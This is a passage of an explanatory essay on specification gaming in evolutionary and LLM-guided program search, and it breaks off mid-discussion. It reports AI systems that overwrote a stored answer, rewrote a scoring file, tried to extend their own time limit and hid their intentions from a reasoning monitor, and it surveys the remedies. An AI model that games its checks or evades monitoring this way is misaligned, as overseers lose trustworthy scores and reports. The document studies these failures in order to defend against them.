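The reply does not apply to the falling walkers or the radio. Sims's simulator measured speed correctly, and a falling tower does move. Layzell rewarded strong signals on purpose and couldn't simply remove that reward, because without it the search had nothing to improve on.

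An ordinary bug matters much more when a search can exploit it. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the 1980s video game Q*bert, using the game's own points as the score. The player found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended, the platforms blinked, and its points rose rapidly. It scored nearly a million, while the previous record for a program was about 24,000. People had been playing Q*bert for decades, and even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. Robert Feldt, who evolved the aircraft brakes, later suggested using evolution to look for bugs in software.

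None of these cases requires a program to have goals or a will. The program that deleted the answer files also gave its competitors perfect scores, which a program scheming to win would be unlikely to do. Eurisko once produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. That heuristic was one of the first Eurisko chose to remove, which ended the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that stopped reproducing whenever they were being tested. They survived because the test removed organisms that reproduced too quickly, so selection produced behavior that looks like deception.

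We can't conclude from the same evidence that evolved programs never have goals. A circuit of 32 cells and a heuristic that writes its name on a list are too simple to plan anything, so we can learn very little from them about what a search might produce if it could build programs that plan.

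## Program search with language models

Classic genetic programming creates new programs by randomly cutting and grafting code, so it is not surprising that GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human code and conversation, so it would presumably be less likely to propose a sort that discards the numbers. Dharna and colleagues describe the hope that the old exploits may have come from narrow systems that lacked the context to identify them as wrong, and that a model with some common sense would stop producing them.

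They conclude that the exploits have continued, and that language models can "supercharge" them. The evidence so far supports the first claim much better than the second.

### The loop with a model in it

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, and AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, share most of their design. FunSearch evolves a single function, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole codebases. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, break the usual loop into five steps:

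1. Choose one or more parent programs from an archive, favoring those with high scores.
2. Put the parents' code into a prompt, with a description of the problem and a request for improvements.
3. Have a language model write an edit.
4. Run the edited program and compute its score.
5. Store the program and its score in the archive, and go back to step 1.

The language model replaces random crossover and mutation, while selection works much as before. AlphaEvolve also divides its archive into "islands", separate populations that exchange their best programs only occasionally, so that one early successful program does not take over all of them at once.

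FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. In a 3 × 3 grid, the four corners form a cap set, and adding any fifth point would complete a line. For example, the center lies between two opposite corners. Mathematicians want to know how large cap sets can get in grids with many more dimensions, where there are too many possibilities to try them all.

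In FunSearch, the model wrote a function that gives every point a priority, rather than listing the points itself. Other code used the priorities to build a set, and the evaluator checked that the set was valid. In the 3 × 3 grid, a function that ranks corners first would produce the four-corner set.

Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected this to work so well, because its models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. In a variant of the problem, the researchers noticed that one high-scoring function used each position only through its remainder when divided by 4, so it gave the same priority to points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They confirmed that the set it built had the same symmetry. They then searched only among symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and made the largest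 improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of cap sets.

Anyone can verify this result without trusting FunSearch by checking the list of points for lines, using code independent of the search.

### The stored answer

Other FunSearch tasks were easier to exploit. Novikov describes programs that altered their own inputs or shared variables, or returned complex numbers when the scoring code expected ordinary decimals. Some returned lists of identical values, which triggered special cases in the score. On one task, the evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. FunSearch located that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

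The program that deleted GenProg's answer files exploited a similar weakness, but random edits can produce a deletion by chance. Some of the FunSearch exploits depended on what the model had learned about software. For example, it predicted which functions a library contained from the way programmers usually name them. Novikov suspects that searching for code is especially prone to exploits, because code can interfere with the system that runs it in ways that more restricted objects cannot. The team saw these examples over time, and Novikov does not say how often they occurred.

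### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

A user study of AlphaEvolve, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a direct test of the hope. It followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Each experiment starts from a statement of the goal in ordinary language, a simple initial program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The model's prompt includes the statement of the goal, so the model writes programs with access to the designer's intention, or at least the designer's best attempt to describe it.

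Exploits were still a frequent problem. One user reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. The evaluation function was unchanged, but it measured the list using the program's definition of length instead of the normal one. Another user said that when a run seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating".

The AlphaEvolve team had tried to prevent this. Before each run, a second model scanned the set-up for weaknesses the team knew from earlier exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues judge that this scan caught many common problems, but exploits still often appeared during the search. Users learned to run short trial experiments, look at the results, correct the score and start again. They mostly looked at pictures of the constructions, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

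Part of the difficulty is that a score has to guide the search as well as describe the goal. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat slices as possible. Counting slices didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician worried that solutions that cut 99% of the edges might look very different from ones that cut them all. Layzell had faced a similar choice with his oscillators, where rewarding a strong signal helped the search make progress but also allowed the radios to score well.

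The mathematicians published several papers on what they found, so the exploits did not stop the system from being useful. Describing the goal in words did not eliminate the exploits, and we can't tell whether it made them rarer because Bäuerle and colleagues do not count them.

### A missing size check

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy by how well a model did on a long-text benchmark after the policy had shrunk its cache.

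Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, and the best existing policy in the comparison scored about 71. The researchers found this suspicious, checked which tokens the new policies kept, and found that they kept all of them. The evolved code still sorted the tokens by importance but no longer shortened the list to the allowed size, and the evaluator did not check how many tokens the policies returned. Once the researchers restored the missing step, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

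This exploit required no ingenuity, since any programmer might occasionally leave out the last step of a calculation. The model produced an edit with that error, and selection promoted it. Nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate.

A language model's common sense may not protect a search, because even a sensible model makes occasional mistakes. A single AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, so a mistake that occurs in one program in 10,000 is likely to appear at least once.

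Poudel and colleagues did run the search for 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, it had discovered a program that scored about 90.7 and relied on the same three signals as the researchers' own best policy, which scored about 91, although the run had started from a very different design. By round 1,264, a program that scored about 95.6 had replaced it as the leader. The new program did nothing, because it also kept every token. This time the faulty edit was in a part of the file that a comment marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not include the restriction and the code that applied the edits did not enforce it.

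### How one inflated score spreads

Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which the language model can read files, run code and fix its own errors before it submits a program. They tested it on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles may not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634.

No real packing can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' areas can add up to at most 1, and for a given total area the radii add up to the most when all the circles are the same size. In runs where nothing screened out exploits, Vesper's stronger model produced programs that scored more than 10 billion.

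Such a program can take over quickly in Vesper, which has five islands of at most five programs each. The system picks a parent from the top 20% of programs with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so a program with a score of 10 billion will be the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs.

If the program's children always inherit the exploit and each new program replaces the lowest-scoring one, versions of the exploit fill the island after about five more programs on average. Every 50 programs, the system copies the best program on each island to the neighboring islands, so the exploit can reach all five islands within 200 programs. Runs with the stronger model averaged between 338 and 742 programs, depending on the settings. Programs without the exploit cannot displace those with it, because no real packing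 scores anywhere near 10 billion.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that the rest of such a search becomes effectively meaningless. But in their own runs without screening, the best program with a possible score reached 2.63599, slightly better than both the human record and AlphaEvolve's result. Either the exploits appeared late, or enough programs without exploits survived to produce new ones.

### Remedies, and what got past them

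One remedy is to restrict what the model can edit, which Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Let the Barbarians In* after running searches on ten problems in computer systems. Restrictions can help the search as well as protect the score. On one of their problems, free access to high-level library functions led to trivial speedups, and they suggest withholding such functions to push the search toward new algorithms. But the off-limits comment in the cache experiment shows that a written restriction is not enough and the software has to enforce it.

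*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for harnesses that would help a language model write code that both works and resists attack. A harness is everything around the model that turns it into a working agent, including its prompts, tools and control code. The search could rewrite almost all of the harness, but the system protected the scoring files by saving a copy before every edit and restoring it afterwards. The harness also contained its own tests. The easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it, so a separate check made sure that every old test was still there.

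To see whether these precautions mattered, the researchers ran the search without the isolated container or the restored files. The agent immediately targeted the file that computed the scores, and the run then reported 100% on every measure.

Time limits and similar settings need the same protection. The AI Scientist could edit the code that set its two-hour limit, and it tried to extend the limit to four hours. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time, but that a more devious system might be harder to catch. Yu and colleagues ran each evaluation in a container that had no network access and capped time, memory and processor use. Because the container enforces these caps from outside the harness, the harness cannot extend them.

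Locking files does not help when the exploit is in the program's answer, as with the redefined list, so the evaluator has to check the answer. In the cache experiments, Poudel and colleagues now require most policies to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats, and they reject violations instead of giving them a low score. In the circle-packing experiments, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from unscreened runs.

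These checks are easy to run and effective, but somebody has to think of them and get them right. The limit for circle packing is safe because geometry guarantees it. Krenn was just as sure that his optical parts could not produce more than nine dimensions of entanglement, but he was wrong. An evaluator set to reject anything higher would have thrown away his discovery.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses, catch a different problem. One variant of the harness search scored 100 on its 30 search tasks for code that was both working and secure, up from 46.7 for the original harness. All the protections were in place, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code that the winning harness produced and found that it was not secure. This variant received the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The researchers blame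 the acceptance rule, because it judged each harness on the same tasks that the search was optimizing for.

They therefore also tested harnesses on 30 tasks involving unfamiliar kinds of crash. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that rewrites its own code, raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on the unfamiliar ones. Some of its harnesses treated every program as having one of the faults found in the search tasks. Harmony Harness raised security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20 on the unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar task is worth about 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but a 20-point gain amounts to about six tasks.

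A held-out test will still miss an exploit that works on every task. The cache policies that kept everything scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, although the search had used only a small part of it. More questions of the same kind would not have exposed these policies, because a model with its whole cache does well on all such questions.

The last remedy is to have a second model review the candidates. In Vesper, a reviewer reads each program after it has been scored and judges whether it really solves the problem. Programs that the reviewer flags cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models writing the programs, with and without access to a history of earlier attempts. Each row of the table gives results from two runs with the reviewer and two without.

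| Model writing the programs | History available | Programs per reviewed run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

In the figures Ishibashi and colleagues report, the best valid score was never higher with the reviewer than without it, although they write that the reviewer improved results for the stronger model. Reviewing also used part of a fixed budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. On this problem, throwing out impossible scores at the end worked at least as well as using a reviewer. A reviewer might be more useful on a problem where nobody knows which scores are impossible.

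The flagged percentages are also only the reviewer's opinion. They include any false alarms and leave out any exploits that it missed.

Yu and colleagues also use a reviewer, to reject edits that seem to fit only the search tasks. They don't show it the failures that prompted an edit, because a model that has seen a real failure can justify almost any change that addresses it. They designed a test of the reviewer that plants bad edits of increasing subtlety, along with good edits that look suspicious. However, they report no detection rates, so we don't know how well the reviewer works. Because the reviewer is itself a learned model, the search could also find edits that exploit its mistakes.

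### What the model's knowledge changes

Language models have widened the range of what a program search can discover. One problem that Cheng and colleagues studied was how many copies to make of each "expert", a specialized part of a large model, to spread work evenly over a system's processors. One search used a method that Alexander Hamilton proposed in the 18th century for dividing seats in Congress among the states. Suppose there are ten copies, and the workloads call for 4.7, 3.3 and 2.0 copies of three experts. Hamilton's method first rounds these down to 4, 3 and 2, then gives the leftover copy to the first expert, which has the largest remainder. Cheng and colleagues credit this idea with part of a 13-fold speedup.

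Another search found a method for ordering database transactions that uses an idea from voting theory. It beat the standard method by 60% on a version of the problem with no published solution. Random grafts would be very unlikely to produce either idea. The search cost no more than about $30 for each of the ten problems.

Not every search did this well. On one of the ten problems, the search found no improvement, and on the original version of the transaction problem it only matched the published method, which the model had probably seen in training. In the cache experiments, the researchers contributed more than the search did. They redesigned it several times, and the starting program for the last round already scored about 91.2, to which evolution added about 0.2.

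The same breadth of knowledge has widened the range of exploits, as the redefined list and the guessed library functions show. It is less clear whether it has also made exploits more common. The only direct comparison here is in Vesper, where the reviewer flagged many of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's. The difference is probably real, because the weaker model never produced an impossible score even when nothing was screening its programs, but it comes from only two models and one problem.

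Poudel and colleagues, by contrast, recommend models that reason more, which they expect to be more likely to respect a restriction that the software does not enforce. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. A stronger model may be better both at following a rule it has read and at finding a gap that no rule covers.

Knowledge of human behavior can sometimes keep a system from using an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players and then from rewards. It found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without using up any materials. This earned the reward for making the item, but the item was unusable. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games did not develop this habit. The researchers think this version had learned the proper method thoroughly because people reliably make their first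 tools correctly at that stage.

In a standard program search, though, the model only proposes programs. It might easily recognize that a policy which discards nothing is useless, but the loop never prompts it to judge the programs. Adding a reviewer is the only remedy here that brings the model's common sense into selection. A reviewer is worth adding only if it catches exploits that simpler checks would miss, and the Vesper results don't show that it did.

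## Whether changing the objective closes the gap

Whenever the search for x² + x returns a wrong program, the designer could add a test that the program fails and run the search again. This process must eventually end if the degree of the polynomials is limited, but otherwise the designer can never be sure of having added enough tests.

Some researchers hope to keep up with exploits by repeatedly changing the objective. This sometimes works, usually when a change removes the cause of an exploit instead of its latest form.

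### Patching by hand

Charles Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, in research that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and those that performed certain computing tasks could run faster and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues explain that Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness to mutation, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

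Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test no matter how fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

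Repeating the test would not have solved this. An organism that performs the task with probability p in each test passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tests would let through only about one in 1,000 organisms that perform the task half the time, but 60% of those that perform it one time in 20.

Ofria's third fix worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so behaving differently during a test no longer helped an organism survive.

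Other hand patches have worked the first time. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach evolving robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. After the developers fixed the bug in the game engine that allowed this, the robots went around. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning controller for an experimental fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The engineers removed its control of those coils and retrained it successfully. Both patches took away an ability the system did not need for its task.

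### Automatic patching

Patching by hand is slow because somebody has to notice each exploit. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated the process for simulated regulations. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning instead of evolving programs, but the loop is similar:

1. The model reads a regulation, a list of how many points each outcome earns, and any patches added so far. It writes several plans for scoring well. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
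2. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences from fixed rules, and gives the plan a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other valid plan earns 0.5 plus its rank within the group, on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1 plus its rank if it beats the best score so far. Training then makes high-reward plans more likely.
4. The system turns each successful loophole into a written patch, adds it to the list and returns to step 1.

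Of the 72 simulated environments, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the historical fixes, and the model found about 61% of the original loopholes. It found about 52% of the planted loopholes in the other 40 environments, half of which are set in invented worlds.

One environment covers airline tickets. A flight from A to C that stops at B can cost less than a flight from A to B, so some travelers buy the longer ticket and leave at B, which airlines forbid. The model's plan included this trick, along with using carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to C, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten historical fixes.

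The training explains only part of the result. Without it, the same model found 54% of the historical loopholes by writing many plans, with no patches to respond to. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 61%, more than the trained version. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of some of them.

To see what happens when patching continues, the researchers extended five of the historical environments from 10 rounds to 100.

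| Regulation | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between loopholes and patches does not stabilize. Loopholes kept accumulating throughout the 100 rounds, and later plans often followed the wording of the patches but used the same underlying trick. Many patches restricted the outcome that earned the points without restricting the trick itself. The best scores came in the first half of each run, and the final pass rate was usually zero. That pass rate isn't clearly a success, because a long enough list of patches could also block honest plans.

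Harsher penalties helped little. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

### Judges that learn

When nobody can write down a good score, a system can learn one from people's judgments. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The system inferred a reward from these choices, but the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

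Language models can also act as judges. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, uses one model to write puzzles and another to label the skills needed to solve them. It sorts the puzzles into an archive with a place for each combination of skills, and is designed to fill as many places as possible.

In one experiment, the researchers started ACES with only three puzzles. The generating model began to open its code with comments listing many advanced skills that the puzzle supposedly required, even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labeling model copied these claims, so most of the archive filled up and the system seemed to have produced a great variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the solution's code, without the generator's description. The comments then no longer affected the labels, though the model could still mislabel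 the code.

Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem that was harder to isolate. It uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can correct the weaknesses. At first, a prompt's fitness was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found some prompts that worked, but also some so unlike ordinary text that the classifier misclassified safe answers as unsafe. These useless attacks filled the archive.

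No single comment or input caused the problem, so the researchers could not fix it by hiding something from the classifier. They replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers instead of scoring each one separately. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this judge was more resistant to exploits, which does not mean that the search could not fool it.

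Another approach is to keep retraining the judge on the system's latest answers. A learned judge is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, and training moves the system's answers away from those. Wang and colleagues report that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the drift between the score and real quality, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

### Opponents that check each other

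When two populations compete, the objective can change without a person or judge rewriting it, because each population faces a harder test as the other improves. This works only if each population gains by exposing the other's weaknesses.

PAIRED, a method for training game-playing agents, has three parties. A generator designs levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The aim is to train a protagonist that can cope with many kinds of level. If R_A and R_P are the total rewards of the antagonist and the protagonist, the generator and the antagonist both try to increase

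R_A − R_P,

and the protagonist tries to reduce it. The generator gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail, or from a trivial one, because both succeed. It does best with levels that the antagonist has shown to be possible but the protagonist has not yet mastered.

The researchers also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the generator applied forces to the robot's joints and could adjust them while the agent was moving. According to Dharna and colleagues, the generator appeared to recognize which agent it was facing, and it made the task easy for the antagonist and very hard for the protagonist. Suppose two equally skilled agents would each score 6 under the same forces. If the generator helps the antagonist score 9 and holds the protagonist to 1, the difference between their scores rises from 0 to 8, although neither agent's skill has changed.

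The generator and the antagonist earned the same reward, so this apparent collusion did not require an agreement. The researchers never fully established how the generator told the agents apart, but it may have recognized them by differences in how they had learned to move. Choosing the forces in advance and applying the same ones to both agents would presumably close this loophole.

In a similar case, researchers trained one CycleGAN network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, while a third network checked whether the maps looked real. A map should not contain enough detail to rebuild the original photograph. But the first network encoded the missing detail in a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second network used it. The maps still looked real, which was all the third network had learned to check. In one example, black dots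 on a white roof disappeared from the map and reappeared in the rebuilt photograph.

Competing populations can also fail without colluding, for example by cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if most of one population plays rock, selection favors paper in the other, then scissors in the first, and eventually rock again. Each new strategy beats the one before it, so judged by their win rates, the programs seem to improve steadily, but they have learned nothing lasting. Keeping old opponents and testing new programs against all of them makes such cycles easier to detect.

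Another failure occurs when one side gets too far ahead. If every program in a population loses every match, they all have the same score, and selection cannot favor any of them. Something like this happened when researchers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with no outer boundary. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, so the seekers always lost.

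The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it. The agents then became inventive in the ways the researchers had hoped. Hiders barricaded themselves into rooms, and seekers used ramps to climb over the barricades. But the agents also found more errors in the physics. Seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because agents could move themselves even when they were off the ground. Hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at the right angle, where seekers could not reach them. Competition did not correct this behavior because neither team had any reason to avoid impossible physics.

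Competition has worked extremely well where the test for winning measures exactly what the designers want. The designers of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, wanted it to win at Go, and the rules of Go determine who wins. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for new ones that professionals now study.

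### Searching without a goal

A more radical response is to stop rewarding progress toward a goal. Kenneth Stanley had this idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones become parents. He was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. He probably would not have started with a face if he had set out to breed a car.

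Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this experience into an algorithm called novelty search. It describes each candidate's behavior in numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot ends up, and compares it with the behavior of other candidates, past and present. The usual measure of novelty is the average distance to the few most similar behaviors. The most unusual candidates become parents, even if they are bad at any particular task, because they may lead to something useful later.

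Novelty search still has a score, which a program can exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game *Pokémon Red* in which the designer wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to explore, so it earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had already seen. The agent left the first building but then stayed in the starting town, where small changes on the screen from moving water, flowers and passers-by kept earning it rewards. The designer raised the amount of difference needed for a reward, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map.

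Whether a result counts as an exploit depends on the goal. Batra and colleagues searched for many different ways for a simulated humanoid to move, including every possible proportion of time with each foot on the ground. They removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls over. The robot then fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. This would be an exploit in a test of walking, but it was a success here because the researchers wanted variety. They had assumed that moving with so little foot contact was impossible.

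Some artificial-life systems have no explicit score. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, programs copy themselves with occasional mutations, and the system removes the oldest programs and those that cause the most errors. Ray wrote the first program by hand and expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. Lehman and colleagues report that the system produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

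Parasites soon appeared. A program in Tierra finds the code it needs by searching for a matching pattern, and the search can lead into a neighbor's code. Some programs lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbor's instead, so they were shorter and took less processor time to copy. Their hosts evolved patterns that no longer matched the parasites' searches. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

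Ray gave the programs no task and hoped for a rich and unfamiliar tree of life. The parasites were part of what he wanted, so they didn't exploit his design, even though they exploited their hosts in the biological sense.

Later experiments did not even start with a program that could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. They used an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in half again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. If S is such a program and F is any other, the interaction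 amounts to

S + F → 2S.

This result depends on the language. The researchers saw no self-copying programs arise in SUBLEQ. That language is even simpler, but the shortest self-copying programs people have written in it are much longer. Random search can also find self-copying programs, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found some this way in Lisp.

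The 2024 paper attributed the first self-copying programs mainly to programs modifying themselves and one another. Some of the same researchers later tested this directly in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a detector that can spot a self-copying program before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to test to find one.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first success |
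| --- | --- |
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Interaction did better than purely random bytes but worse than random bytes from a better-chosen mixture. The value 64 helps because it can set the program's reading and writing positions one program length apart, ready to make a copy. By Dembski and Marks's measure, the choices in the last row amount to log₂(29,000,000/94,000), or about 8.3 bits, compared with random bytes. Self-copying programs still needed interaction to spread through the soup.

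The soup had no score, so its programs could not produce an exploit as defined here, which requires both a score and an intention that the score fails to capture. Even without a score, there can still be a gap between what the experimenter wants and what survives. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier system by Walter Fontana in which functions acted on one another to produce new functions. The whole population often turned into copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. This function was very good at persisting but not very interesting, and it was banned in some experiments.

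### When repair converges

The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends updating evaluators along with the systems they judge, but warns that the two can settle on the same shortcuts. If a model and its judge learn from each other, their growing agreement doesn't show that either is right. The survey describes a system that tried to produce its own reward signals and often failed to develop a reliable judge without human preference data. Evidence from outside this loop need not come from people, since the rules of Go provided it for AlphaGo Zero.

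Wang and colleagues also favor training the judge to resist the model's current exploits, with the judge and the model improving in turns. This should work better than letting the judge and the model agree with each other, but it strengthens the judge only against exploits the model has already found. The hide-and-seek teams also competed hard, but the researchers still had to fix the boundary themselves.

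A repair can make an exploit harder to see without making it less common. In an experiment described in the survey, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning during programming tasks caught more exploits than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, some models learned to leave their intentions out of the written reasoning and continued to exploit the tests. Ofria's organisms had done much the same by far simpler means, because selection acted on how they behaved in the test. A monitor that is not used in training does not create this pressure to hide exploits, although people then have to decide what to do about the ones it finds.

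Even a patch that makes exploits rarer may not be enough if the search also becomes stronger. In the earlier example of one exploit per 10,000 candidates, a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A patch that blocks nine-tenths of these exploits cuts the chance to about 10%, but a search through 100,000 candidates brings it back to 63%. To keep the chance near 10%, the designer needs another equally effective patch each time the search grows tenfold, unless a patch removes all remaining exploits, as a limit on the degree can do for polynomials.

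## Whether machines that build machines still depend on people

People wrote the search program in nearly all of these experiments. But a search program can also find better search programs, which can then find still better ones. People write the first program in such a chain and perhaps none of the later ones, so it is less obvious that the later ones depend on people.

### Samuel's regress

Samuel expected machines to build machines but thought they would still depend on people. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported his views for *Fortune* magazine. He predicted programs that would modify their own rules, or the way they modified them, and programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. But he insisted that no machine could do any of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed. In his 1960 article, as extracted in Today in Science History,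 he wrote that a machine "will not and cannot" do so. His argument describes a regress, a chain in which each link depends on the one before, that always leads back to a person.

He went further, claiming that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people would remain dominant. He also claimed that people's ability to control a mechanical brain would grow with their understanding of it.

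Samuel allowed one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the human brain might act independently of people, though he put the chance of building one at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. (Burck adds an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures of 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each give roughly $10 billion.)

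Samuel conceded that the mechanical brain might act independently, even though people would have built it too and shown it how to proceed. The regress alone therefore does not rule out its independence, and Samuel was relying on the difficulty of building such a machine.

The statistician I. J. Good described a similar chain but expected a much more dramatic result. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby. People would educate the second machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He predicted "an explosive development in science" at that point. Good's chain starts with human teachers, as Samuel's does, so both men thought the machines would originate with people.

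### Machines that make machines like themselves

It is natural to suspect that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, in which case long chains would peter out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that this need not happen. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death, describes a machine with four parts:

- A, a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it.
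- B, a copier, which copies any description.
- C, a controller, which runs A, then runs B, and attaches the copied description to the new machine.
- φ(A + B + C), a description of the other three parts.

The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C. It then gives the same description to the copier and attaches the copy to the new parts, which completes a second machine. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy without interpreting it. The description therefore does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever.

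Now add the plan of some further device, D, to the description:

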